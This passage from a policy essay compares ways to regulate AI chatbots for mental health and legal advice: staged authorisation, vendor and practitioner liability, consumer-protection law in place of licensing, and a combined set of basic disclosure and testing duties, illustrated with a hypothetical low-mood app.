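Both TEMPO and staged authorisation need people to read the data. Jennifer Dixon, head of the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the health service has the staff and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. Utah tried to supervise dozens of companies with two employees and let its audits lapse.

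### Making the seller liable

Vets and doctors who use AI may be liable for mistakes they cannot detect. Lawmakers could move that liability to the vendor, which chose the training data and has seen the test results. The vendor would then have a financial reason to test its product properly.

NCSC reports that a website covered by North Carolina's exemption for legal documents may not disclaim liability, limit the damages a customer can recover or make customers sue in another state. The Stanford series on ChatGPT favours product liability over licensing rules. In MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the British commission asked how the parties involved in using a device should divide responsibility.

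TEMPO leaves much of the responsibility with the practitioner. Fierce Healthcare reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient who uses Limbic's service. This gives patients a person to turn to, but the clinician's responsibility could become a formality if the service grew. A clinician with 200 patients who each talked to the AI for half an hour a week would be responsible for 100 hours of calls a week, far more than anyone could listen to.

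Liability's main weakness is that few victims win. Suppose the low-mood app has 100,000 users and seriously harms ten of them a year, at a cost of $500,000 per person. The total harm is $5 million, or $50 per user. If only two of the ten can prove that the app was to blame, the company pays $1 million, or $10 per user. It has no financial reason to adopt a safety measure that costs $20 per user, even if the measure would prevent all ten cases. Causation is especially hard to prove in mental health, because a person who was already unwell might have got worse anyway.

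Lawmakers could make claims easier to prove by requiring companies to keep test results and conversation records and to hand them over in court. They could also have courts presume that a company was at fault if it had never tested for the type of failure that occurred. Either rule would raise insurance costs, which would burden a small company more than OpenAI.

Practitioners might check less carefully if they could no longer be sued. A fairer division would make vendors liable for errors that a careful user couldn't have noticed, and practitioners liable for ignoring a clear warning or using a product on the wrong patients. A vet would still be liable for using software designed for dogs on a rabbit, but not for the software's hidden tendency to miss tumours.

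The low-mood app has no practitioner, so the harder question is which company should pay. Its maker depends on a language model that another company can change without asking. The FDA holds the maker responsible for the finished device. The agency has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models' limitations and their commitments about updates, and device makers could cite these files in their applications. Innolitics quotes the FDA as recognising that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A maker facing liability would have good reason to demand notice of updates in its contract, but a start-up may not have the bargaining power to get it.

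### Consumer law instead of a licence

Some reformers would replace limits on who may give legal advice with penalties for sellers who mislead or harm their customers. Markovich (2026) proposes this for legal software in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*. Licensing rules would still apply to people who represent others in court, while legal software would be subject to the law on fraud, negligence and false advertising. States could add disclosure requirements and safe harbours, which protect companies that meet published conditions. Markovich runs the Justice Technology Association, and the proposal would benefit products of this kind.

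Markovich objects that licensing rules penalise a tool even when it has hurt no one, and so discourage investment in products for people who have no lawyer. The enforcement record gives this some support. NCSC reports that disputes over unauthorised practice often start with complaints from lawyers rather than dissatisfied customers. It also reports that two-thirds of Americans had at least one legal problem in a four-year period and resolved only about half of these problems. In debt collection cases, as many as 95% of judgments go against defendants by default.

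The white paper offers states three reforms, which they can adopt separately or together.

| Reform | What a state would do | Effect on a legal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Permit vetted tools | Rewrite its rules to allow AI tools that meet requirements on disclosure, data security and transparency | Legal if it passes the vetting |
| Set up a sandbox | Let companies test services under supervision and use the data to revise the rules | Legal while the company takes part |
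| Narrow the offence | Punish unlicensed practice only by those who present themselves as lawyers | Legal outside court if its maker never calls it a lawyer |

The third reform is closest to Markovich's proposal. Alaska already has such a rule, and Texas exempts software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. Both depend on labels and legalize the loophole, so a company could sell untested advice on evictions as long as it avoided the word "lawyer". This fits awkwardly with the white paper's warning that few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied. The other two reforms would give a state more chance to find out whether the tools work.

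Markovich also relies on recent court decisions. An Oregon appeals court wrote that a generative AI program "is not, itself, a lawyer", and Markovich infers that only the person using it can practise law without a licence. That doesn't follow, because the company that sells the program could be the one practising. Markovich's stronger example is *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which the US Supreme Court protected professional speech by eight votes to one. The decision could help companies challenge licensing rules, though the free speech argument has had mixed results. Upsolve won an injunction on these grounds in New York in 2022 but lost it on appeal in 2025.

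Remedies under consumer law come late, and they often depend on a victim who knows what went wrong. A tenant who loses a home because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline may never discover the mistake, and compensation won't restore the tenancy. The FTC's settlement with DoNotPay came years after customers had paid. Markovich would reply that most of these customers would otherwise have had no help. That is a good reason to let the tools operate, but it doesn't justify exempting their makers from publishing test results.

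Markovich doesn't extend the proposal to health. If lawmakers applied it to the low-mood app, the company would be safe as long as it made modest claims and took reasonable care. Consumer law could deal with an app that falsely promised to cure depression, but it would be less useful against one that promised nothing and handled a crisis badly, because the user would have to prove negligence.

### One chatbot under five designs

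The table shows what the low-mood app's maker would have to do under each design if lawmakers adopted it in full. The details of the basic duties and liability rules are illustrative, since no law sets them out for such an app.

| Design | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Function and risk | Rate the app on both scales, test how it handles crises and long conversations, confirm the results with actors or patients, and obtain authorisation | Monitor performance, report harm and retest when the language model changes |
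| Basic duties for everyone | Register, take a standard test and publish the results, including failures | Report serious incidents and let independent clinicians read a sample of conversations |
| Conditional entry | Submit safety data and a plan for measuring results, and arrange a clinician's supervision | Report regularly, seek full authorisation by an agreed date, and stop if the reports are missing or show harm |
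| Seller liability | Buy insurance and do whatever testing the insurer requires | Keep records and compensate users whom the app harms |
| Consumer law | Hold evidence for every advertising claim and explain the app's limits | Answer in court if an agency or a user shows deception or negligence |

The designs differ mainly in who bears the burden and when. Under rules based on function and risk, the company must pay for compliance before it has any customers, and some useful apps may never launch. Under consumer law, the company can start almost immediately, but injured users bear their own losses unless they win a case. Conditional entry spreads the burden over time and requires the most work from the regulator.

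Lawmakers could combine these designs, and the basic duties are the best place to start because they produce information the other designs need. The FDA can't rate an app's risk accurately without knowing how often the app fails. A regulator needs results to decide whether to continue a conditional permission, and an injured user needs records to prove a case. Publishing a standard test score would also cost a start-up much less than a clinical trial. But a published score wouldn't protect a user who never reads it, so an app that talks to people in crisis should also have to pass a minimum safety test before launch.

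None of this would achieve much if it applied only to specialised apps, because users can have the same conversation with ChatGPT, and OpenAI has no reason to apply for conditional entry to a market it already serves. Lawmakers could instead apply the duties to any chatbot that more than a set number of people consult about their mental health. OpenAI would then have to publish how ChatGPT handles a crisis, and users could compare it with the low-mood app.
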